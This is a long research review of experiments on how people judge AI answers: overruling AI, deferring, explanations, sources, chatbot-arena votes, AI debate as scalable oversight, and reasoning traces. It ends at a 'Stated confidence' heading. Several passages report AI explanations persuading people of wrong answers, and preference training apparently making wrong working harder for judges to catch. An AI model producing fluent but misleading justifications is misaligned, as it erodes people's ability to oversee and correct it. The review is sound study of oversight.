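Chen and colleagues studied how people use their knowledge when they overrule an AI, by having 26 participants think aloud while predicting people's incomes and classifying biographies. Some participants had a strong sense of the right outcome and rejected an AI prediction that contradicted it. Some had views about which facts mattered and found that the AI's explanation relied on the wrong ones. Others suspected that the case was of a kind that AI handles badly, which is a belief about the AI rather than the subject. Chen and colleagues call all of these intuition, a term that also covers heuristics and instinct, so a participant could overrule the AI for any of these reasons and be wrong. Most of the participants were highly educated and used to machine learning, so the study is better evidence of the ways people can reason than of how common each one is.

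The dermatology experiment directly tests expert judgment against imperfect advice. Each physician answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, with sources, and could revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over the 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

In 219 of those decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of them (78%) and the physician in 48 (22%). The physicians' final answer was right in 141 (64%). Their knowledge helped them choose, but they would have been right more often if they had always taken CORA's answer. Over all 736 decisions, CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more often than the physicians who used it.

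The physicians also gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one. They kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that one did. Experts can abandon a right answer when the evidence appears to contradict it. The study had no lay group, so it could not measure how much the physicians' training protected them.

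These results fit a wider pattern. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but they beat both when the people were better. The quiz teams are an exception, since their AIs were more accurate than they were and the teams still scored higher than if they had always picked the better of the two AIs' answers. They had two suggestions to compare instead of one, and they nearly always deferred to an AI when they had no answer of their own.

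### People who do not know the answer

Ideally, people who lack the knowledge to answer a question notice this, and either decline to answer or look for help they have reason to trust. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or decline each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Some also had access to an AI, which the researchers had chosen because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

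Without AI and with no money at stake, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% with AI. In the fourth experiment, people without AI declined to answer 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. People with AI declined 2%, got 11% right and got 87% wrong. The third experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, which averaged 30 without AI and 76 with it.

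Participants with AI gave more answers than the others but got fewer right. The AI must therefore have displaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right, as well as filling gaps, though some of those would have been lucky guesses, such as the colour of a turtle. A wrong suggestion also strengthened people's feeling of knowing, when a weak feeling should have warned them that they didn't know the answer. This is a serious problem for the premise that people can tell when they know something, because they may lose that ability once they have read a fluent answer.

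Financial incentives helped a little. In some conditions, participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. These participants consulted the AI less and were right more often, but still did much worse than people without it. At the rates in the fourth experiment, the average participant would have lost about 36 cents over six questions with AI and 3 cents without.

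The experiments provide little evidence about how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because Marcoccia and colleagues picked both the questions and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, so that the advice would fail. The stronger models they checked, including GPT-5.5, were often right on the same questions, and a participant who followed one of those models would usually have gained. The experiments do show that people without the relevant knowledge did not notice that the advice was bad.

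The experiments also differed from the tournament in two ways that may matter. Participants did not have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, so they could overlook that they had no answer of their own. They also had only one AI. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a web search can make people pause by turning up conflicting sources, whereas a chatbot gives a single decisive answer. Two AIs that disagree might also make people pause, but the experiments did not test this.

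### Answering when one knows and deferring otherwise

The obvious way for people to use domain knowledge is to answer the questions they know and defer to the AI on the rest. This rule can be more accurate than either the people or the AI alone, even if nobody judges the AI's answers. For example, if people know the answers to 30% of questions, and the AI is right on 60% of both the questions they know and the ones they don't, the rule gives 30% + (70% × 60%) = 72% accuracy.

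Recchia and colleagues think that something like this contributed to an influential result in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. Together they did better than either did alone. Participants described strategies such as cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts, which Bowman and colleagues suggested had helped.

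In the transcripts, Recchia and colleagues found that longer conversations went with worse answers on questions of factual knowledge, the reverse of what might be expected if cross-examination was the reason. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The longer 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* reports the same pattern in a replication with a stronger model, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8.

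On a second task, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time. They were unlikely to know the answers in advance, so the rule would not have helped. On this task, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy (4.5 messages in both cases).

The evidence is suggestive at best. People ask more about harder questions and get them wrong more often, so longer conversations would go with wrong answers even if every extra message helped. Recchia and colleagues therefore claim only that the rule may explain some of the gain. Their experiments add some support, because when they chose subjects that participants knew little about, people chatting with a model did no better than the model alone.

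The rule gives less oversight as models improve. In the example above, it adds 12 points to the AI's accuracy. If the AI improves to 95% and people still know 30% of the answers, it adds 1.5 points. The smaller gain is not necessarily a bad sign, because there are fewer errors to catch and people would still catch 30% of them. But if the AI learns what its users know, its remaining errors fall on questions where they defer to it. People then no longer catch any of its errors, though they and the AI may score very well together. In the tournament, teams had the right answer 16% of the time when both AIs were wrong, which suggests that people's knowledge already covered only a small part of what these fairly weak systems got wrong.

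The rule also gives no way to choose which AI to defer to when two disagree. A person who can neither recognise the right answer nor rule out the wrong one has to rely on some other cue.

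## Explanations attached to each answer

When tournament teams could not settle a conflict from their own knowledge, they most often went by the explanations. An explanation may contain evidence that the reader can check. In the nitrogen case, a player who redid the sum in RodeRunner's explanation would have found the mistake. A reader who can't follow a derivation may still take its detail and technical vocabulary as signs that the system knows the subject. An explanation may also persuade readers of an answer whether or not it is right. Experiments can partly separate these roles, because useful evidence should raise acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones, while persuasion alone raises both.

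The explanation attached to an answer may not describe how the model reached it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as text about why the answer is correct, which need not be why the model gave it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) raises the same doubt about reasoning traces, the text that some models generate before answering. An unfaithful explanation can still be good evidence for an answer, since a valid proof establishes its conclusion however the model got there, but it is a poorer sign of the model's competence. When Kim and colleagues needed explanations for wrong answers, they asked ChatGPT why each wrong answer was correct, and it produced text much like its ordinary replies. A team learns little from a good argument for one answer if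 the model could also argue well for the other.

### The case for following the better explanation

People who choose the answer with the better explanation assume that correct answers tend to come with better explanations, that readers can tell which explanation is better, and that readers judge explanations by quality rather than something else, such as length.

Take the conflict cases in which exactly one AI is right. Suppose the right answer has the better explanation in a share b of them, and readers choose the answer with the better explanation in a share s, whichever answer that is. Their chance of picking the right answer is

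bs + (1 − b)(1 − s).

If the right answer has the better explanation 80% of the time (b) and readers choose the answer with the better explanation 75% of the time (s), they are right 65% of the time, which is lower than either number. If readers can't tell which explanation is better, s is 50% and so is their accuracy, no matter how often the right answer has the better explanation. If something irrelevant draws them to the worse explanation and s falls to 40%, they are right only 44% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

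### What players chose and what went with right answers

Gor and colleagues looked for such a mismatch in the tournament by measuring 57 features of each explanation. Software computed 49 of them, including word count, readability, hedging words and overlap with the question's wording. GPT-4o gave five-point ratings for the other eight, including how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question.

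The researchers then ran a separate logistic regression for each feature. This method uses one number, such as a word count, to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They counted how often each feature correctly predicted whether the AI's answer was right, and how often it correctly predicted which of two explanations the players selected.

The best predictors of a right answer were all among GPT-4o's ratings. Question understanding predicted correctness 76% of the time, citing specific clues and showing subject knowledge 74% each, and coherent reasoning 72%. Simpler features predicted the players' choices, with quotation marks doing so 70% of the time, similarity in meaning to the question 66%, and words shared with the question 63%. These three features were weak predictors of whether the answer was right. Only citing clues, which the paper calls evidence grounding, was among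 the best predictors of both correctness and the players' choices. Teams also abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

The team that trusted System 1's citation more was responding to this kind of grounding, which players can immediately check against the question's wording. The researchers selected that example, so it illustrates the finding but adds little support.

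Gor and colleagues conclude that people trust surface features and don't use better signs of correctness. The regressions don't establish this, because the two sets of percentages measure different things and have different baselines. The AIs were right 59.4% of the time, so calling every answer right would score about 59%, and question understanding improves on that by about 17 points. For a choice between two explanations, guessing scores 50%, and quotation marks improve on that by 20 points.

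A bigger difficulty is that the first set of regressions compared answers across all questions, whereas the players compared two answers to the same question. A feature may separate questions that were easy for the AIs from hard ones and still be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. The teams' results suggest that this happened. They were right in 85% of their choices between conflicting AIs. If question understanding had identified the right answer in 76% of those pairs, it should have matched the teams' choices about 68% of the time (0.76 × 0.85 + 0.24 × 0.15), even if no player had read an explanation. But the features rated by GPT-4o predicted the teams' choices only 44% to 58% of the time. The calculation is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that these features were much less useful for choosing between two answers than the 76% figure implies.

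GPT-4o may also have known many of the answers. A rater who knows the right answer will tend to find that its explanation shows more understanding, but a player without that knowledge could not have seen this in the text. A link between quotation marks and choices also does not show that the quotation marks influenced players, because most choices rested on domain knowledge. Players who did not know the answer still picked the right AI 83.3% of the time, which would be hard to do using surface features that are only weakly related to correctness.

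### Experiments with and without explanations

Randomised experiments avoid some of these problems by giving people the same answers with and without an explanation. Nearly all of these experiments use a single AI.

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations help people decide. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with such an AI more often would have raised their accuracy, even an explanation with no information in it.

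Bansal and colleagues therefore ran tests in which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, the group without them was right 89% of the time and a group with them 88%. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's recommendation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews did not show this pattern, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help.

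Kim and colleagues repeated the test with the kind of text that chatbots write. Each of 308 American adults answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, with help from "Theta", an invented AI. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies using ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Each reply had an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither, and each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The last column below averages the results for right and wrong answers.

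| Shown with Theta's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Accuracy is low because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. People therefore found many of the wrong answers more plausible to begin with.

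Without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by 4.6. We would expect a larger rise for right answers if the explanations contained useful evidence, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. When Theta was wrong, explanations also raised people's average confidence from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale.

Persuasion should do less harm when two AIs disagree and both give explanations. If both explanations make their answers equally more attractive, the effects cancel and the choice depends on other cues. The danger is that one explanation may be more persuasive for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as length, polish or assertiveness. An experiment with a single adviser cannot measure that danger, and it probably overstates the harm from persuasion that both explanations share.

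#### Contradictions inside an explanation

People can spot some flaws without knowing the subject. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues prepared for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, make the share about half. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it did not.

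None of the twelve explanations for right answers contained a contradiction. In this small set, a contradiction always signaled a wrong answer, but few explanations had one. Most people shown a contradiction still accepted the wrong answer, so many had missed or discounted it. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions where they appeared may have differed from the rest in other ways.

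### Evidence that people actually read

Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones more than explanations did. Adding sources to a bare answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and cut acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and overall, participants clicked links in only about a quarter of the replies that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links and 19.5% when there were none. Careful people may click more, so the links may not have caused the whole difference. The links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which readers cannot count on elsewhere. Some participants treated the presence of links as a reason to believe an answer, and 29 said they had rejected answers for lacking them.

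People use evidence more when it is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two documents per claim that they could open inside the task window. Of these, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong, but they made people less likely to open every document. Without a written explanation, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

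Participants in this experiment chose between using the AI's verdict and doing "more research", so they could avoid a mistake without working out the answer. Warren and colleagues had first asked whether each claim was true, but pilot participants read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The documents also did not name their sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable, so people can treat evidence as a surface feature too.

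#### Full text, passages or an AI's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three aids for checking AI answers. They gave 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found, and asked whether each was correct. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search method had matched most closely to the answer, and the third saw a language model's explanation.

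Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they made different mistakes. The estimates in the two middle columns come from the paper's accuracy and acceptance figures and the 30% share of wrong answers.

| Aid | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 85.7% | 91% | 74% | 45.8 |
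| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 84% | 81% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 98% | 41% | 25.4 |

People with the AI explanation worked fastest and missed more than half of the errors. Their overall accuracy held up only because most of the answers they judged were right. When two AIs conflict and exactly one is right, half of the answers are wrong. At the rates in the table, people judging such a mix would be right about 82% of the time with the article or the paragraphs and 69% with the explanation.

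Explanations may work better in ordinary use than they did in this experiment. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify whatever answer it received, though it sometimes produced an objection to a wrong one. But they told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct, so participants had reason to treat a one-sided argument as an independent check. The gap in accuracy also appeared only for answers that summarised or listed several points. The three aids worked about equally well for short facts such as a location.

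### Readers who can follow but not solve

The readers in Irons and colleagues' experiment could in principle have found every answer in an article. Palod and colleagues studied people who had no such way to check. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges, each with a model's answer. Half of these answers were right. Participants could understand the subject matter but probably couldn't solve the problems, and they earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

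People who saw only the answer judged it correct 57.3% of the time, compared with 66.0% for people who also saw an explanation arguing for it. Their judgments were right 53.8% of the time without the explanation and 58.3% with it. Each group had only 25 people, who made eight judgments each, so the 4.5-point gain in accuracy is well within the range of chance, and the rise in acceptance may also be due to chance. The experiment also tested reasoning traces and arguments for and against the answer.

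Results on the LSAT were much better. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people agreed with 62.5% of an AI's correct answers when they saw only the answer, and 89.2% when they also saw a language model's explanation. They recovered from 27.5% of its wrong answers without the explanation and 47.5% with it. Persuasion alone cannot explain both improvements, because it would have made people worse at catching errors.

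An LSAT question contains most of what a reader needs to check the reasoning, since the task is to judge whether one statement follows from others. That may be why explanations helped more there than on chemistry exam questions. But Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, with explanations based on an expert's, and found no gain. They wrote the supporting arguments for wrong options in the same tone and at the same length as those for right ones, which would have removed some of the differences in quality that readers could otherwise use to tell them apart. Even in the newer experiment, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

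For people who can already check an answer, an explanation may add nothing. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test to judge answers to competition problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working, too small a difference to mean much with so few people. Language models that had to judge the same answers without reasoning first improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the working. The working helped judges that could follow the steps but had not worked through the problem. Among people choosing between two AIs, those who know something about the subject but not the answer may benefit most from explanations.

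### Votes between two chatbots

People face something closer to a choice between conflicting AIs on sites that show two chatbots' replies side by side and ask users to vote. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 such votes in seven weeks of 2025. Users asked whatever they liked and got anonymous replies from two of 13 models with web search. Many replies cited web pages, so the votes show whether people favour citations that support the text or any citations at all.

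The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a score and converts the difference between two scores into the odds that one beats the other. They added features of the replies, such as length and number of citations, to see which were associated with winning. Longer replies and replies with more citations won more often.

Miroyan and colleagues had a language model check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Users tended to favor replies with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.29), and favored those with more irrelevant citations almost as much (0.27). In either case, one more unit on the study's scale would raise a reply's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect on which reply users preferred.

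The votes show which reply users preferred, which may not be the more accurate one. Only about a fifth of the requests were for a simple fact, and many others, such as requests for recommendations or creative writing, had no single correct answer. Miroyan and colleagues also stress that their analysis is correlational, so users may have preferred a reply with more citations because of its content. Some of the citations counted as irrelevant were on a related topic or supported something close to the claim. The votes are still fair evidence against the assumption that readers can tell which explanation is better, at least when they would have to open a link to find out.

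These preferences can also affect the explanations, because developers train models to produce responses that people or other models prefer. Zhu and colleagues followed one small open model, Tulu 3.1, through its training. They took wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems that language-model judges had marked correct when shown only the answer, and measured how often the judges caught the error once they saw the working. The judges caught 71.7% of these errors before the model was trained on preferences and 60.2% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made the working behind wrong answers more fluent and so removed signs of the error.

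Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to be among the hardest to check, mainly because judges missed more of their wrong answers. The judges in this comparison were small language models, which had agreed only moderately with the 19 students. The strongest systems tested, such as Grok 4, are well behind today's. If people respond the same way, explanations for right and wrong answers will become closer in quality as models improve, and will be less help to readers when two strong systems disagree.

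## Arguments for both answers

A one-sided explanation leaves readers to think of the objections themselves, which is hard if they don't know the subject. When two AIs disagree, each can argue for its own answer, so readers at least see the case for each. How much this helps may depend on how the two arguments are presented.

In a debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers, read each other's arguments and reply before a judge decides. Without replies, the judge has two one-sided arguments, and neither advocate has to address the weak point in the other's argument. The tournament teams also saw one-sided arguments without replies. In a for-and-against explanation, one model gives reasons to accept an answer and reasons to reject it in a single text.

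How the sides are chosen also matters. The tournament's AIs argued for answers they had produced themselves, so support from a usually reliable system was already some evidence for an answer. Debate experiments normally assign the sides, often to two copies of the same model, so the judge learns nothing from which debater backs which answer and must rely on the arguments alone.

### Why debate should favour the truth

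Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight. They hoped that people who could not check an AI's answer directly could still judge an argument about it between two AIs.

The proposal assumes that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one. A false answer conflicts with the facts somewhere, so its defender has to deny evidence or explain it away. But some falsehoods are easy to defend in front of a layperson. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had AI debaters argue about ten scientific and technical topics. One false position was that nobody can capture an image of a black hole, because an object that lets no light escape would look completely black. This sounds like common sense, and rebutting it requires knowing that telescopes can pick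 up the glowing gas around the hole. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), which collected 3,000 human ratings of answers to commonsense questions, found that arguments written by language models could make implausible answers seem more plausible.

Debate also relies on the opponent to expose the flaw, and the opponent may not find it. Two copies of one model have the same gaps in knowledge, and a long argument can hide a mistake that neither side can find. Carro and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped AI judges only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

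Finally, a judge who knows less than the debaters has to recognize that the flaw has been exposed. This is easy when the judge can check the point, as with the wrong sum in the nitrogen case, but harder when the debaters simply contradict each other. In one of the debates Carro and colleagues generated, one side pointed out that the supersonic airliner Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other maintained that supersonic passenger flight had never worked, so there had been nothing for the United States to ban. Anyone who has heard of Concorde can tell who is right, but anyone else sees only two confident assertions. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends finding out whether judges respond to a critique by checking the claim or just take the critic's word for it.

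A debate can fail at any of these steps. Suppose the debater with the true answer exposes the flaw in a share e of cases, and the judge recognises this in a share r of those. In a further share f of all cases, a bad rebuttal convinces the judge of the false answer. If the judge guesses in the rest, the calculation is the same as for domain knowledge, and the chance of a right decision is

(1 + er − f) / 2.

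If e and r are both 70% and no bad rebuttal ever succeeds, the judge is right 74.5% of the time. If bad rebuttals succeed in 20% of cases, the judge's accuracy falls to 64.5%.

### People judging AI debates

Early experiments used questions about long texts that the judges could not see or had no time to read. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer these questions. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single advocate. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that non-expert judges reached up to 88% accuracy with AI debaters.

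The results differ partly because the debates gave the judge different information. In the 2023 and 2024 studies, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, so a debate could supply decisive evidence. Later experiments on the same reading task also let debaters use quotations that the judge knew to be genuine. The 2022 debates were short and, according to Carro and colleagues, lacked full access to the information. The studies also measured debate against different standards. Parrish and colleagues asked whether debate helped people at all, while Michael and colleagues compared it with an advocate who argued for the wrong answer half the time, which is an easier standard to meet.

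Two recent experiments measured people's judgments before and after a debate, and compared debate with a single AI advocate that argued for the wrong answer in about half of cases. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o, with access to relevant sources, argued one or both sides over three rounds, and the judges could ask questions. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 and gave each judge one pair of statements, such as two accounts of American policy on supersonic flight.

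| Topic and format | Judgments | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single advocate | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, single advocate | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

On the COVID-19 claims, judges did about ten points better after a debate than after hearing one advocate. Debate helped mainly by making them less likely to abandon a correct view. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, 8.6% of debates ended with a switch from right to wrong, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one advocate. The advantage of debate was 15.2 points for these judges and 4.7 points for the sceptical ones, but this difference could be due to chance. Each judge assessed several claims, so the 448 sessions provide less evidence than 448 independent judgments would.

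Carro and colleagues found a larger but less certain gain. Their judges' accuracy started below 50%, which left unusual room for improvement. The 95% interval for their final accuracy runs from 47% to 67%, so they may have done no better than chance. The final nine-point gap between debate and the single advocate would arise by chance about one time in four.

Another 232 people in the experiment read debates of the same kind before discussing them. Among all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% before the debate to 59% after it, and the interval for the final figure, 53% to 64%, is above chance. This gain of about ten points is a better estimate than the sixteen in the headline result. The researchers supplied the statements and did not have experts in each field verify them.

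The single advocate raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale but did not improve their accuracy. Debate raised confidence from 58 to 68. People who hear only one side may feel that they have learned more than they have.

Neither experiment tested two separate arguments without replies, so the gains may come from hearing both sides, and it is unclear how much the replies add. This matters because a person who asks two chatbots the same question usually gets two explanations that don't respond to each other.

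### Compared with an AI that is usually right

The single advocate in the COVID-19 experiment argued for a falsehood half the time, and few people would keep using an adviser that was wrong that often. The results allow a rough comparison with a better adviser. Judges were right in 84% of sessions when the advocate argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If people responded in the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, they would be right about 70% of the time, the same as after a debate. With a more reliable adviser, they would be right more often than after a debate. But when two AIs conflict and exactly one is right, half of the answers are wrong, so an advocate that is right half the time is the fair comparison for that choice.

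Recchia and colleagues tested arguments for both answers, without rebuttals. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, with two possible answers per question. Participants first answered alone, then questioned a GPT-3.5 chatbot and could revise their answer. Before the chat, half of them read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. When the researchers asked the model each question directly, it was right on exactly three of each participant's four questions.

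People who read both arguments got 73% of their final answers right, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. However, people who read both arguments moved less toward the model's guess and were more accurate than the others when that guess was wrong.

An overall average can easily hide a benefit that occurs on only a quarter of the questions. If the two groups did equally well when the model's guess was right, the four-point overall difference corresponds to about 16 points on the questions where the guess was wrong. In conflict cases with exactly one right answer, the same benefit would add about eight points. This is a rough projection from an exploratory result. Recchia and colleagues had not planned to analyse these questions separately, and they treat the experiment as preliminary in the published version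 of their paper.

The chats also make the result harder to interpret. Across both groups, participants gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions where the model had guessed wrong. In 20 of those cases, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. The contradictions suggest that some people can find a model's weak points by questioning it, but they would find fewer in a more consistent model.

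#### Looking for the other side

If nobody presents the opposing case, people can look for it themselves. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions in the same fields over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and an argument for it, then researched online for about 20 minutes. The model's answer was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also got the model's suggestions about what to check.

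The suggestions did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to guide a layperson's research productively. Ten people who did the research without any AI were right 73% of the time, and two of them did better than all 106 of the others.

Online research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in the group that earned an extra 15 dollars for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. If they are right, access to opposing evidence is not enough, and someone may have to present the opposing case to people, though the experiment did not test this.

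### One text for and against

In their experiment with entrance exam problems, where the AI was right half the time, Palod and colleagues tried giving people both sides in a single text. Besides the group that saw only the answer and the group that saw a one-sided explanation, there were three more groups of 25 people. One saw the reasoning trace of the model, DeepSeek R1, and another saw a summary of the trace. The last group saw reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong, both written by another model.

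| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Judgments right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.8% |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.3% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.4% |
| For-and-against explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

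The last column comes from the paper's main results. Its appendix gives slightly different accuracies, such as 53.1% for the answer alone, which match the acceptance rates better.

Reasoning traces and for-and-against explanations led to the same accuracy in different ways. People who saw the trace accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, while the for-and-against text made people more critical. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the for-and-against text. If the AI were right only 20% of the time, they would judge 52% correctly with the trace and 56% with the for-and-against text.

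Choosing between two AIs removes much of this difference, because a general tendency to accept or reject applies to both and cancels out. The choice depends on the gap between the two acceptance rates, which is about 21 points with either text.

#### Stronger claims than the data allow

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the for-and-against text genuinely helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this contrast. Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. False trust, their term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 47.3% with the answer alone and lower in every other condition, including 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the for-and-against text.

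The sample is also too small to rank the conditions. The for-and-against group was 7.3 points more accurate than the group that saw only the answer, but the interval around that difference is −2.6 to 17.0. The advantage looks more secure in a regression that allows for differences between people and questions (p = 0.032). Only two of the twelve comparisons across accuracy and the two acceptance rates pass the usual 5% threshold. One is this advantage, and the other is that people accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided explanation than with the for-and-against one.

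The experiment is modest evidence that people are less likely to accept a wrong answer when they read objections along with the case for it than when they read only the case for it. It gives no evidence that people are more accurate overall with a for-and-against text than with a reasoning trace.

The quality of the objections probably matters too. In one example in the paper, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed errors someone might make, such as mishandling a substitution, but no actual error. A careful reader could take this as a sign that the answer was right, but others might see only a list of problems.

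#### Reasoning as persuasion

Readers who said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% for readers who said it had not. The paper's figures imply that the AI was right in about 55% of the first group of cases and 44% of the second. Readers therefore relied heavily on the feeling of having followed the reasoning, which was only a weak sign that the answer was correct.

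Seeing an AI's reasoning can also make people rely less on what they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The length of the reasoning made almost no difference, so people may respond more to its presence than to its detail.

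*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) examined reasoning that contained errors. Readers who agreed more with the model's answer reported more trust and detected fewer of the errors. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations similarly seemed to increase reliance on an AI's predictions without making decisions more accurate. Participants who saw only the predictions already relied on accurate ones more often than inaccurate ones.

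One-sided explanations can still help when readers can check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, where readers could check the explanations for LSAT questions, the explanations raised overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. That gain is larger than any in the recent debate experiments, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Someone choosing between two AIs may benefit less from a second argument than from one claim they can verify.

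## Stated confidence

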